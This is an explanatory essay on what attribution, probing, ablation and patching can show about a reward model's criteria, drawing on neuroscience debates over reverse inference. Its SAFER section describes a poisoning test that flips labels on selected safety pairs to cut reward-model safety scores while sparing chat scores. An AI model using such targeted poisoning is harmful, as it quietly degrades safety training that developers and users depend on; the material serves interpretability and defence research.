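# What correlational attributions and causal interventions can show about a reward model's criteria

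## What is a reward model's criterion, and what would count as evidence for one?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score for how good the response is. Developers build reward models because nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an open question, but it is easy to collect judgements from people or other AI systems about which of two responses to the same prompt is better. From these judgements, the reward model learns to score responses that nobody has compared. Developers then use its scores to train a language model, usually through reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring behaviour more frequent. They also use the scores to pick the best of several candidate answers and to evaluate finished models.

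*A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses reward models alongside two other sources of reward. In mathematics and coding, a program can often check an answer against a known solution. For open-ended tasks, developers can write a rubric, a list of explicit requirements that a language model grades one at a time. Anyone can read a rubric to see what it rewards. A reward model outputs only a score, such as 3.2, from which a reader can't tell whether the response earned it by being right, being long or flattering the user. Researchers therefore look inside the network for the answer. Neuroscientists have studied brains in much the same ways, and have argued for decades over what they can conclude from their findings.

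### How a reward model learns and computes its score

The training data consist of preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, one with the label "preferred" and the other "dispreferred". The Bradley-Terry formula turns the two scores into a predicted probability that the preferred response wins:

$$P = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-\Delta r)}, \qquad \Delta r = r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{dispreferred}}$$

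A reward difference of 0 gives 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score changes no predictions. A single score therefore means little without another to compare it with.

Training adjusts the network to make the choices in the data as probable as possible under this formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that this amounts to logistic regression on reward differences. The gradient weights each pair by 1 − P, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) likens to a search for hard examples. A pair with equal rewards gets a weight of 0.5. If the rewards differ by 3, the pair gets a weight of about 0.05 when the model orders it correctly and about 0.95 when the model has it backwards.

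The training loss has no term for correctness or any other property of a response, so a model can lower it by scoring any property that separates preferred from dispreferred responses in the data. If longer answers win more often, a model that scores length will predict the choices better than chance, whether the annotators cared about length itself or about thoroughness, which came with length. The model also cannot learn a distinction that does not appear in any of the training pairs.

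Developers usually build a reward model by taking a pretrained transformer language model and replacing the part that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) with a reward head. The transformer keeps a running hidden state for each token, a list of 4,096 numbers in a typical model with 8 billion parameters. Each layer adds to that state twice, first through an attention sublayer that brings in information from other tokens, then through a multilayer perceptron (MLP) that processes each token's state separately. Researchers often suppose that a property such as length varies along a line in the space of hidden states, which they call a direction. They can find candidate directions automatically with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a few active units from a large dictionary. They call the directions it finds features.

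After the last layer, the reward head reads the hidden state h of the final token and computes

$$r = w \cdot h + b$$

where w, the head vector, holds one weight for each number in h, and b is a constant that cancels out of every reward difference. Since h is a sum, the score is a sum too:

$$r = w\cdot h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell}\left(w\cdot \text{attn}_\ell + w\cdot \text{mlp}_\ell\right) + b$$

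with one attention term and one MLP term for each layer ℓ, plus a term for the embedding, the state before the first layer. (A normalisation step rescales h before the head reads it; the equation folds that step into w.) Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, built a software library for looking inside reward models around this equation, and attached a caution to it. The term for a layer measures what that layer wrote into the final state. It does not measure how the score would change without the layer, because later layers read what earlier ones wrote and respond to it in nonlinear ways. Take out layer 5 and layers 6 to 32 all receive different inputs.

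Reward models range from about 350 million parameters to 70 billion. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) describes two that appear often in this research, both built on 8-billion-parameter Llama models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 was trained on about 80,000 preference pairs, after its developers removed 4,957 that overlapped with the prompts of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models. ArmoRM rates a response on 19 separate objectives, such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and a small gating network weights them according to the prompt. It therefore has no single head vector, so Nadaf's library uses the average of the 19 objectives' vectors.

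### A criterion is a causal claim about the text

A criterion of a reward model is a property of the response whose change, with the rest of the response held fixed, changes the score. This is a causal definition, and it follows Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, who measure how a reward model responds to a property W by the average effect

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(x,\, y \text{ with } W) - R(x,\, y \text{ without } W)\right]$$

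where x is the prompt and the two versions of the response y differ in W alone.

Comparing the average scores of responses that have a property with those of responses that lack it can mislead, because the two groups may also differ in other ways. Reber and colleagues give the example of a collection in which very negative responses happen to contain more typos and sloppier formatting. Comparing scores by sentiment then mixes the effects of all three, and can show a large gap even if sentiment itself has no effect on the reward model's scores. A larger collection with the same correlations would have the same problem.

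The definition has weaknesses. The average effect of removing helpfulness from helpful responses can be quite different from that of adding it to unhelpful ones, so a claim about a criterion should say which responses it covers. An average can also hide a criterion completely. For example, if extra length raises the score of explanations and lowers the score of yes-or-no answers by the same amount, the mean effect may be zero. Holding the rest of the response fixed is also difficult, because a longer answer needs extra words, and a reward model could score padding differently from added detail. Reber and colleagues accept that some of this ambiguity is unavoidable, but the experimenter can state exactly which change to the text the claim is about.

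Whether a reward model has a criterion is separate from whether that criterion is a good one. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) calls length a spurious factor for mathematics problems because changing a solution's length can move the score considerably while its quality stays the same. "Spurious" here describes the relation between length and what people wanted. Length would be a problem precisely because it would still be a real criterion of the reward model.

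### What "the model rewards length" might mean

Someone who writes that a reward model rewards length could have any of several claims in mind, and they need different evidence.

- Length correlates with the score. Longer responses in some collection get higher scores, perhaps only because the longer ones there are more often correct.
- Length can be read from the activations. Given the hidden state, a simple classifier can tell long responses from short ones. A network that processes text is likely to carry some trace of how much text there was, so this is a modest finding.
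- Length contributes to the score. A researcher splits the score into parts, as in the sum above, and the parts linked with length get a sizeable share.
- The score depends on length. Change the length alone and the score moves, which is just what it means for length to be a criterion. There is an internal version as well: take the information about length out of the activations and the score moves.
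- A particular component serves length and not some other property. Disabling it should upset the scoring of length and leave the scoring of, say, correctness alone. A component that simply passes along everything later layers need would fail this test, however much damage its removal did.
- Length still governs the score when a policy, meaning the language model in training, learns against the reward model. Researchers test a reward model on some stock of responses, its audit distribution. The policy will go on to produce responses that are not in that stock, some of them strange.

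A claim in this list doesn't necessarily imply the ones above it. In a collection where long answers are usually wrong, a model that rewards both length and correctness may show no correlation between length and score, even though length is a criterion. The score can also depend on a property that no simple classifier can detect, if the network represents it in too complex a form.

### Four methods and their counterparts in neuroscience

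Attribution divides a score among input tokens, components or features without changing the computation. Its counterpart in neuroscience is the activation study, which uses a scanner or an electrode to record which parts of a brain become active during a task.

Probing fits a probe, which is a simple classifier or a direction, to a model's activations and tests how well it predicts a property. Neuroscientists call this decoding. For example, they use a classifier to predict what kind of object a subject was looking at, based on a recording of brain activity.

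Ablation removes a component, feature or direction and measures the change in the score. It resembles a lesion study, in which a deficit after damage to a brain region counts as evidence that the region helps produce the behaviour. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) both draw this parallel.

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) defines patching as overwriting an activation in one run of the model with the activation from a run on a different input. Here too, the researcher measures the change in the score. The closest analogue in neuroscience is electrical stimulation of neurons, though a current is much cruder than an activity pattern that the same network produced on another text.

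Reward models are in some respects easier to study this way than ordinary language models. Nadaf notes that a reward model has one output number to explain, whereas a language model has a probability for each of some 50,000 tokens, and that a preference pair supplies the two contrasting inputs that patching needs. Reward models are also far easier to study than brains, since a researcher can record every activation and repeat any run. These advantages do not determine how a given result should be interpreted.

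### Why evidence for one claim cannot stand in for another

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that researchers keep conflating three kinds of finding that neuroscientists slowly learned to separate: that a system represents some information, that it uses the information, and that the component carrying the information plays a particular role.

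Experiments on human vision by Grootswagers and colleagues illustrate the gap between representing information and using it. The category of an object can be decoded from broad parts of the visual system, but only some of those representations predict how people categorise what they see. Language models show the same gap, since they encode grammatical properties that their training task never required. A reward model could easily do the same, because it starts as a language model and probably inherits many distinctions that don't affect the score.

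Showing that a reward model uses a component does not show what role the component plays. Suppose removing a component lowers the score of long responses. The component might measure length, detect bullet points, or supply something that a later component needs to work. Hu and colleagues give an example from zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region disrupts the bird's song at once, but permanently damaging it causes only a temporary deficit, so the immediate disruption reflects the shock to the rest of the circuit as well as the region's function. They propose stating beforehand what operation the component is thought to perform, then using that to predict where and when the effect should appear, which later quantities should change, and which should stay the same.

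They add that even a correct list of roles leaves out how the parts depend on each other, and their best example is a study of mice. While a mouse waits to make a planned movement, neurons in both halves of a frontal motor area show activity that predicts the movement. Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced one half, which disrupted its activity, but the activity recovered quickly. When they silenced both halves, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. Each half could hold the plan alone and restore the other, so an experimenter who had silenced only one might have concluded that it hardly mattered.

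Results depend on how they are measured, and the unit of explanation (a neuron, a feature, a circuit) is a guess that needs testing. In the prefrontal cortex, for example, information about a task remains decodable after researchers exclude the neurons that respond selectively to it. Similarly, researchers could find a "length neuron" in a reward model and still miss most of how the model handles length.

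Hu and colleagues ran no experiments for this paper, and none of their cases involves a reward model. The cases show that one of these findings can occur without another, in both brains and networks. How often that happens in reward models is an empirical question.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts the evidence differently, using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder. The lowest rung covers associations (whether A goes with B), the second covers interventions (whether changing A changes B), and the third covers counterfactuals (whether changing A would have changed B for a particular input). Evidence from one rung does not support claims on a higher one. The paper's running example is refusal in chatbots, but the same reasoning applies to reward models. If a probe can read a response's length from layer 12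 of a reward model, a researcher can claim that length is decodable from that layer. If altering the activations there changes the score, the researcher can also claim that effect, but only for the responses tested. Neither result shows that layer 12 computes length. They also don't show that it is the mechanism for scoring length, since other routes through the network might produce the same effect.

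Evidence from the right rung must also exclude rival explanations. Joshi and colleagues call this the problem of identifiability, and they illustrate it with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Nobody can tell the filings apart by looking at them, weighing them or picking them up, but anyone can with a magnet. Similarly, finding out whether a network treats sentiment separately from topic requires inputs in which one changes and the other does not.

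Joshi and colleagues ran a pilot study of how well published claims respect these limits, using 186 claims from 50 papers on the internals of models. The wording of 53.5% of the claims allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported, and 12.4% were two rungs too high, typically where a probing result was reported as "the model encodes X". A language model did the main annotation, and other models repeated it with only moderate agreement. The coding scheme also put "encodes" on the top rung, even where a writer may have meant only "decodable". Recoding a dozen borderline claims lowers the 53.5% to 47%. The figures depend on a strict reading of verbs, and Joshi and colleagues state that the figures don't measure whether the findings themselves are true.

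Their third rung, counterfactual claims, may matter less for reward models than they suggest. They hold that such claims need a structural model that says what stays fixed, which ordinary patching lacks. That is a serious obstacle with a brain, because nobody can rerun the same moment with one neuron changed. But anyone can rerun a reward model on the same response with one activation changed, and the same change gives the same score each time. For claims about activations on a single response, the second and third rungs therefore differ little. The rungs differ more when the claim is about the text, because "This answer would have scored lower had it been shorter" has no single truth value until someone says which shorter answer is meant.

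A more practical objection, which Joshi and colleagues take from Nanda and colleagues (2025), is that researchers should pick a measurable proxy task for the real goal, see which methods help with it, and stop worrying about what the internals truly represent. A developer who finds an edit that makes a reward model score padding less highly may well feel that this is enough. The reply is that success on the proxy task is informative about the real goal only if it rules out explanations under which the method would succeed on the proxy task but fail at the real goal. This matters for reward models because the real goal is good behaviour from a policy, and training will push that policy towards high scores wherever they occur, including in cases the proxy task never covered.

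*An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues, 2024) criticises many studies for finding a component with a causal effect on behaviour and treating its location as the explanation. The paper points out that neuroscientists knew for a long time which brain circuits were involved in speech processing, but understood what the parts did only after someone proposed the steps of the computation. It recommends describing a system at several levels, from what it computes down to which parts carry out the computation. A reward model's criterion belongs to the top level because it is a fact about how scores vary with text. Ablating a layer gives a fact about the bottom level, and drawing a conclusion about the criterion from that fact requires a further argument.

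Vilas and colleagues also ask for severe tests, which are likely to reveal that a hypothesized mechanism is absent when it is. One way to find out whether a method can do this is to try it on a system whose design is already known.

### A toy reward model

Here is a very small system of that kind. Every response has three properties, each either 0 or 1: C means that it is correct, L that it is long, and A that it agrees with the user's opinion. The network has four internal units:

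- h1 = C
- h2 = L
- h3 = 0.9 L, a slightly weaker backup for h2
- h4 = A

The score is

$$r = 2\,h_1 + \max(h_2, h_3) + 0\cdot h_4$$

A real reward head only multiplies and adds, so the maximum represents the nonlinear computation that a real network's layers do before the head. The preference pair consists of a response with all three properties and a response with none.

| Response | C, L, A | h1, h2, h3, h4 | Score |
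|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0.9, 1 | 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 |
| Dispreferred | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

The reward difference is 3, so the model predicts with 95% probability that the preferred response wins.

Because we know the whole formula, we can apply the definition of a criterion directly to find what the model rewards. Making the preferred response incorrect, with nothing else changed, lowers its score from 3 to 1. Making it short instead lowers the score to 2, since a short text sets both h2 and h3 to zero. Making it disagree with the user leaves the score at 3. Correctness and length are therefore criteria, worth 2 points and 1 point, but agreement is not, even though h4 registers it perfectly.

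We could not have learned any of this from the preference pair alone. A reward model that scored only agreement, with r = 3A, would also give the two responses scores of 3 and 0, and so the same 95% preference probability.

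## If a feature linked with a criterion is active, is the model applying that criterion?

Looking inside the toy model might not have settled the matter. All four units are active on the preferred response, including h4, which fires whenever a response agrees with the user. The formula multiplies h4 by zero, so h4 adds nothing to the reward. A researcher who knew what h4 detects and saw it firing might still conclude that the model had rewarded the agreement. Neuroscientists call inferring a process from activity "reverse inference", and they have debated it for twenty years.

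### From activity back to process

In most brain-imaging experiments, the researcher chooses a task that should engage some mental process and looks for regions that become more active than in a comparison task. Poldrack (2006), in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?*, complained of an "epidemic" of papers that reasoned in the opposite direction, from an active region to a mental process. In one of his examples, people playing an economic game could punish players who had cheated them, and a region called the dorsal striatum became active when the punishment was effective. Other studies had linked the striatum with reward, so the researchers inferred that punishing cheats is rewarding. In another study, rats' striatum was more active while they suckled pups than when they received cocaine, and the researchers concluded that suckling was more rewarding.

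Even if a brain region is always active when a cognitive process is engaged, its activity doesn't imply that the process is engaged, just as wet grass doesn't imply rain when a sprinkler could have wet it. The inference would be valid if the region became active only when the process was engaged, but most regions take part in many processes.

Poldrack did not conclude that reverse inference is worthless, since scientists can seldom deduce anything from their data. He asked how much the activity should raise our confidence, which is a question for Bayes' theorem. With X for "the process is engaged" and Z for "the region is active":

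$$P(X\mid Z)=\frac{P(Z\mid X)\,P(X)}{P(Z\mid X)\,P(X)+P(Z\mid \text{not }X)\,P(\text{not }X)}$$

The same theorem is easier to use in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(X\mid Z)}{P(\text{not }X\mid Z)}=\frac{P(Z\mid X)}{P(Z\mid \text{not }X)}\times\frac{P(X)}{P(\text{not }X)}$$

The first ratio on the right, called a Bayes factor, is the region's selectivity, or how many times more likely the region is to be active when the process is engaged than when it is not. The last ratio contains the prior, which is the probability that the process is engaged before anyone looks at the scan. If a region is active in 95% of language tasks and also in 95% of all other tasks, its selectivity is 1, and seeing it active doesn't change the probability that language is engaged.

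Poldrack quantified this for a textbook pairing, Broca's area and language. He searched BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons, for those that reported activity within a cube 20 mm wide in that area.

| | Language comparisons | Other comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Active | 166 | 199 |
| Not active | 703 | 2,154 |

Broca's area was active in 19% of the language comparisons and 8.5% of the others, a Bayes factor of about 2.3. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence. If the prior probability of language is 0.5, activity in the area raises it to 0.69. Pessoa (2014), in *Understanding brain networks and brain organization*, points out that this was if anything a favourable case, because neurologists have long associated Broca's area with language.

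Poldrack chose the prior of 0.5 for illustration, and the result depends heavily on it. Only 27% of the comparisons in the database concerned language. With that as the prior, the probability of language given activity is 166 out of 365, or 45%, so a researcher who inferred language whenever the area was active would be wrong more often than right. Inactivity is even less informative. With the prior of 0.5, it lowers the probability of language only to 0.47, because four in five language comparisons showed no activity there either.

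Selectivity also depended on the size of the region Poldrack examined. A 4 mm cube around the same point gave a Bayes factor of 4.5, and a 40 mm cube only 1.7. Researchers who write "Broca's area" often mean a piece of cortex about as large as a 28 mm cube. Experimenters can't make a region more selective, but they can choose a smaller one, or raise the prior by choosing a task that probably engages the process and collecting behavioural evidence for it. The database's categories also limited Poldrack's estimate, because "language" covers many processes that a psychologist would want to distinguish.

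### Is the anterior cingulate selective for pain?

The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, is active in so many kinds of experiment that neuroscientists have credited it with functions ranging from pain to noticing conflicts between possible responses. In *The dorsal anterior cingulate cortex is selective for pain*, Lieberman and Eisenberger (2015) thought that reverse inference from enough studies could settle what the region does. They used Neurosynth, a database that automatically collected activation coordinates and frequently used words from published papers, and which then covered 10,903 papers.

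They first reproduced the puzzle by showing that papers about pain, executive control, conflict and salience (how much something stands out) all tended to report activity in the region. They then tested how well activity there predicted each topic. At eight points along the region's midline, they computed a z-score for each topic, which measures how strong the evidence is that any association exists. Pain passed their threshold at seven of the points, conflict at one, and the other two topics at none. The highest z-score for pain, 11.98, exceeded the highest for any of the other three topics anywhere in the brain.

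Yarkoni, who created Neurosynth, disagreed. A z-score grows with both the strength of an association and the amount of data, so four times as many studies give about twice the z-score for an association of the same strength. In *No, the dorsal anterior cingulate is not selective for pain* (2015), Yarkoni compared the strengths directly, using the probabilities that Neurosynth computes from a prior of 0.5 for every term. Given activity at one point in the region, the probability was 86% for "experiencing", 82% for "pain" and 81% for "empathic". At another point, the leading terms were "aversive" and "anxiety disorders", and pain ranked lower. The main comparison had also set pain against only three rival topics, although Neurosynth has more than 3,000 terms, and fear, reward and the control of bodily functions such as heart rate were all associated with parts of the region. Even a region that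 responds more to pain than to conflict may still respond to conflict.

Sample size can't be the whole explanation. Neurosynth held 410 studies for "pain" and 531 for "executive", yet the region was still linked far more strongly with pain. Yarkoni accepted that parts of the region respond preferentially to pain, but suspected that the experiments exaggerated the preference. Researchers can easily use a painful device in a scanner, but those who study disgust mostly show people pictures, which disgust them only mildly. Even if the region played the same role in pain and disgust, the pain studies would find more activity.

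Ten researchers, including Wager, Atlas, Poldrack and Yarkoni, then replied in *Pain in the ACC?* (2016). They read the titles and abstracts of 240 studies that reported activity near one of the points where Lieberman and Eisenberger had found selectivity for pain. Of these studies, 12% were about pain and half were about some kind of cognition.

Most of the gap between the 12% figure and Yarkoni's 82% comes from the prior. Calzavarini and Cevolani report in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience* that only 3.5% of the studies in Neurosynth concern pain, against 16% for memory. Yarkoni's figure starts from a prior of 50%, and a rise from 50% to 82% implies a selectivity of about 4.6. Applying that to a prior of 3.5% gives 14%, close to the hand count even though the two figures come from different points in the region. Neither prior is obviously right. The 50% is a convention that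 lets Neurosynth compare common terms with rare ones, and the 3.5% depends on what scientists have chosen to study, which has little to do with how often people are in pain.

Lieberman and Eisenberger answered that they had meant to compare the evidence for each effect, not the effects' sizes. Yarkoni, in *Still not selective*, replied that reverse inference is about probabilities, and that their definition of selectivity could not support the claim in their title. Yarkoni seems right about this. An association can be weak, and no stronger than many others, even when there is strong evidence that it exists. Lieberman and Eisenberger had themselves suggested that the region monitors a wider class of goals relevant to survival, with hunger and social rejection as further cases, which would mean that it is not selective for pain.

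### Defences of the practice

Calzavarini and Cevolani review several attempts to strengthen reverse inference. Machery (2014) proposes dropping the prior and comparing two specific hypotheses by how well each predicts the activity. If a region is active 60% of the time under one process and 20% under another, activity favours the first by three to one. This preserves part of the cingulate result, since activity there may well favour pain over executive control. But the conclusion concerns only those two hypotheses, and both may be wrong.

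Hutzler (2014) proposes conditioning every probability on the task. A brain region that responds to twenty processes in general may respond to only one of those that could plausibly occur in a particular experiment, which makes it highly selective in that experiment. Poldrack had already noted that the prior should depend on the task, and Hutzler extends this to selectivity. The proposal helps only if someone has measured how often the region is active during that task when the process is absent.

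By 2011 Poldrack was more hopeful about large databases and decoding, because researchers can measure how often a classifier identifies the mental process correctly. He also recommended reverse inference as a way to generate hypotheses. Calzavarini and Cevolani build on this second use by distinguishing strong reverse inference, which offers a reason to accept a conclusion, from weak reverse inference, which only identifies a hypothesis worth testing. On their account, the cingulate paper used strong reverse inference, and much of the criticism it drew would not apply to weak reverse inference.

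Henson describes a different approach in *Forward inference using functional neuroimaging* (2006). To compare two theories, a researcher finds a pair of conditions that differ in some process according to one theory but not the other. If the two conditions produce qualitatively different patterns of activity, the result favours the theory that says the process differs, regardless of which regions differ or what else those regions do. (Lieberman and Eisenberger use "forward inference" to mean the probability of activity given a process.)

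His example is memory. People sometimes remember the moment they saw a word, and sometimes just know that they have seen it. On one theory these judgements differ only in the strength of a single kind of memory, and on another they draw on two kinds. Henson and colleagues found one region more active for "remember" judgements and another more active for "know" judgements. To count as qualitative, the difference between the conditions must itself differ between the regions. A significant effect in one region and none in the other isn't enough, because the second effect may be too noisy to detect. Activity in both regions must also change in the same direction from baseline in at least one condition, as otherwise a single process could be exciting one region and suppressing the other.

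The result appeared to favour the theory that there are two kinds of memory. A follow-up experiment found that the "know" region was most active when people were unsure of their answers, whether or not they had seen the word. A defender of the single-strength theory could therefore say that the region checks doubtful memories. Henson concludes that forward inference can only decide between the theories being compared.

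Henson's method could help show whether a reward model processes harm and factual error separately or as one general defect. It could not show that either affects the score. In the toy model, making the preferred response incorrect changes only h1, and making it disagree with the user changes only h4. These patterns don't overlap, even though agreement with the user isn't one of the model's criteria.

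### Features that get their names from texts

A sparse autoencoder produces thousands of unnamed features. To name one, researchers usually collect the texts on which it is most active and ask a person or a language model what they have in common. If the texts are mostly refusals to help with crimes, the feature might be labeled "safety". If it is later active on a new response, that does not by itself show that the reward model is judging how safe the response is.

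This is reverse inference again, in somewhat better conditions than neuroscientists have. A feature is usually a finer unit than a whole layer, much as a 4 mm cube is finer than Broca's area. Researchers can also run the model on as many texts as they want and count how often the feature fires, instead of relying on published results. But the count has to include ordinary texts, because a feature whose strongest activations are all about harm may also fire more weakly on thousands of texts about cooking or tax. If the dataset consists largely of dangerous requests, even a feature that detects apologies or numbered lists will have top texts that seem to be about safety. Test texts may also differ in strength, as in the pain studies. If blatant threats are compared with mild flattery, a feature may respond far more to harm than to flattery simply because the threats were more extreme.

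Suppose, using invented numbers, that a "safety" feature fires on 80% of the responses where harm decides the score and on 40% of the others, so its selectivity is 2. If harm decides the score in half of all cases, seeing the feature fire raises the probability that harm decides the score from 0.5 to 0.67. If harm decides the score in only a tenth of cases, which may be closer to the truth for a general chatbot, the probability rises from 0.1 to 0.18. Out of 1,000 such responses, the feature fires on 80 of the 100 where harm decides the score and on 360 of the other 900, so 360 of its 440 firings are false alarms. Raising the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 would take a selectivity of 81, which means the feature could fire on no more than about 1% of the responses where harm doesn't decide the score.

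Following Hutzler, the researcher could look only at prompts that ask for something dangerous, where the prior would probably be much higher. But the feature might fire on nearly every response, whether the response refuses or complies, because all of them mention the dangerous thing. Its selectivity would then fall to about 1, and the researcher would learn almost nothing from its firing that wasn't already clear from the prompt.

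A more basic difficulty is obtaining the 80% and the 40%. Naming a feature from the texts that activate it shows, at best, how its firing relates to texts *about* harm. The calculation needs its firing rate on responses where harm *changes the score*, and the two can differ completely, as they do for h4 in the toy model. Finding the right rates requires first establishing on which responses harm changes the score, for example by editing the harm out and scoring the text again. That already answers the question for those responses, with no need for the feature. The feature could then still serve as an easy-to-compute indicator for new responses of the same kind.

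### SAFER

Li, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SAFER*, used labelled features to study how reward models handle safety. They trained reward models with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on about 102,000 preference pairs from two safety datasets, and fitted a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features to activations three-quarters of the way through the network. For each feature i they added up its activations at the ends of sentences, over all preferred responses (h⁺) and all dispreferred ones (h⁻), and computed

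$$s_i=\frac{h_i^+-h_i^-}{h_i^++h_i^-+C}$$

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ over all features, which stops rarely active features from getting extreme values. They ranked the features by the size of s, ignoring its sign, and asked the language model GPT-4o to rate the top ones from 1 to 5 for relevance to safety. They kept the 32 features that it rated 5. On a random sample of 100 features, GPT-4o gave the same rating as human annotators more than 80% of the time.

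This formula uses the model's activations and the dataset's labels but not the reward, so a feature ranks highly if it separates preferred from dispreferred responses, whether or not the model uses it to score them. On the toy model's preference pair, h1 and h4 both go from 0 to 1 and get the same s, although only h1 affects the score.

The ratings are also ambiguous. GPT-4o's instructions give "unsafe content or refusal" as examples of what deserves a 5, so a top rating doesn't distinguish a feature for harm from a feature for avoiding it. Li and colleagues use the sign of s to decide between the two. But the top-ranked feature, number 1472, has an s of 0.59, meaning its total activation was at least about four times as high on preferred responses as on dispreferred ones, while GPT-4o described it as capturing content that engages in or promotes harmful material. Perhaps it fires on refusals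 that name what they are refusing. Li and colleagues make a strong reverse inference when they write, in one example, that the reward model favours a response "due to" strong activation of this feature.

They then tested whether the features were useful. They measured how active the safe features were relative to the unsafe ones in each response, and gave each preference pair a safety score based on how much higher this was in the preferred response than in the dispreferred one. In the poisoning test, they took the pairs with the highest scores, swapped the labels "preferred" and "dispreferred", and trained new reward models on the altered data. For comparison, they also swapped the labels on randomly chosen pairs and on pairs chosen by the original model's reward difference. The table gives the results on the safety and chat parts of RewardBench when they swapped the labels on 5% of the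 pairs.

| How they chose the pairs | 1B safety | 1B chat | 3B safety | 3B chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pairs swapped | 92.30 | 89.39 | 94.86 | 89.11 |
| At random | 92.84 | 84.08 | 93.92 | 84.64 |
| By reward difference | 77.70 | 57.54 | 81.08 | 54.47 |
| By the 32 features | 71.76 | 91.34 | 75.14 | 90.50 |

Choosing pairs by the features lowered safety by about 20 points without reducing chat performance, whereas choosing them by reward difference lowered both. Even at 0.5%, or roughly 500 pairs, choosing by the features lowered the smaller model's safety score to 83.11, compared with 89.86 for reward difference.

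In the denoising test, they deleted the pairs with the lowest safety scores and trained on the rest. The gains were much smaller. Deleting 4% of the pairs raised safety from 92.30 to 94.20 in the smaller model and from 94.86 to 96.46 in the larger one. But deleting by the features beat both alternatives at every rate from 2% to 10%.

The ranking alone left open the possibility that the 32 features tracked some quirk of the datasets that GPT-4o mistook for safety. The poisoning result makes that unlikely, because the features picked out pairs whose labels make a large and specific difference to what a new reward model learns about safety. But Li and colleagues changed the labels used to train new models, not the features of the original model. Any tool that could recognise a clear refusal next to a harmful answer might have found much the same pairs, even GPT-4o reading only the text, and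 they did not include such a comparison. Their results are therefore good evidence that the features carry information about safety, but leave open whether the reward model's scores depend on them. A direct test would be to change the activation of feature 1472 on a given response and see whether the score changes. Li and colleagues call this feature steering and leave it to future work.

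## What does dividing the score among tokens, components or features show?

Li and colleagues ranked features in *SAFER* without using the reward model's score. Attribution divides that score into parts, one for each layer, feature or token, which add up to the whole. In the toy model, this is enough to tell h1, which adds to the score, from h4, which doesn't.

### Splitting the score along the head vector

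The final hidden state h is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the sublayers, so each of these parts cᵢ contributes w·cᵢ to the score. A model with 32 layers has 65 contributions, two for each layer and one for the embedding. For a preference pair, researchers subtract each part's contribution to the dispreferred response's score from its contribution to the preferred response's score, and these differences add up to the reward difference.

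The same algebra works for features. A sparse autoencoder approximates h as a sum of directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its activation fᵢ, plus a constant vector, so

$$r \approx \sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i) + \text{constant}$$

Nadaf calls w·dᵢ the feature's reward alignment, which can be computed without running the reward model on any text. A feature with an alignment of 0.5 and an activation of 4 contributes 2 points. The sum is approximate because an autoencoder never reproduces h perfectly, and whatever it misses may also affect the score. The sum also holds only for features of the final state, whereas in *SAFER* a quarter of the layers lay between the features and the head.

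In the toy model, the score of the preferred response is 2 × 1 + max(1, 0.9) + 0 × 1, so correctness contributes 2, length 1 and agreement 0. The score fell by these same amounts when we changed the text. The maximum equals the value of h2, so h2 gets all the credit for length and its backup h3 gets none, although both fire on every long response.

In real reward models, the normalisation step before the head complicates this sum. In Llama models, this step divides h by s(h), the root mean square of its entries, and then multiplies each entry by a learned constant, which researchers can fold into w. Each part's contribution becomes w·cᵢ / s(h). These terms still add up to the score, but every part affects s(h), so each contribution is right only for the state that the network produced. *Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (2026), which applies the method to language models,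 describes the method as a fixed-scale approximation.

Suppose, for example, that the state has two entries, and two components write (1, 1) and (0, 6) into it. The state is then (1, 7), with a root mean square of 5. If the head multiplies the first entry by 10 and ignores the second, the score after dividing by the root mean square is 10 × 1/5 = 2. The first component's share is 2 and the second's is 0. But without the second component, the state would be (1, 1), its root mean square would be 1, and the score would be 10. The root mean square also differs between the two responses in a preference pair, so a component that writes the same thing for both can still get a share of the reward difference.

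Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues measured this error in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025). For each attention head (one of the parallel units in an attention sublayer), they subtracted the head's output from the final state, normalised again, and recorded the change in the model's output as the head's direct effect. On 1,000 texts, the fixed-scale contributions differed from the direct effects by an average of 49% of the effects' typical size. The error vanished in a version of the model fine-tuned to work without normalisation. The error may change the ranking of components less than the sizes of their contributions. A similar comparison in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) found essentially the same neurons to be important, and only the magnitudes differed. Both results come from models that predict words, so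 the error in a reward model could be larger or smaller.

A component's direct effect, even when measured perfectly, leaves out what later layers do with its output. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (2023) compared direct and total effects for 45 components of the language model Chinchilla. The two were only loosely correlated, and the total effects of the two top-ranked components were much lower than expected.

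### How late the reward difference forms

A researcher can also apply the head vector to the running state after each layer, as if the network stopped there. Nadaf did this for both responses in each preference pair and recorded the depth, as a fraction of the layers, at which the difference between their scores first reached half its final value. A depth of 0.90 in a 32-layer model is around layer 29. The table gives the average and standard deviation of this depth, and the average size of the final difference, for 200 RewardBench pairs of each kind (95 for verbosity).

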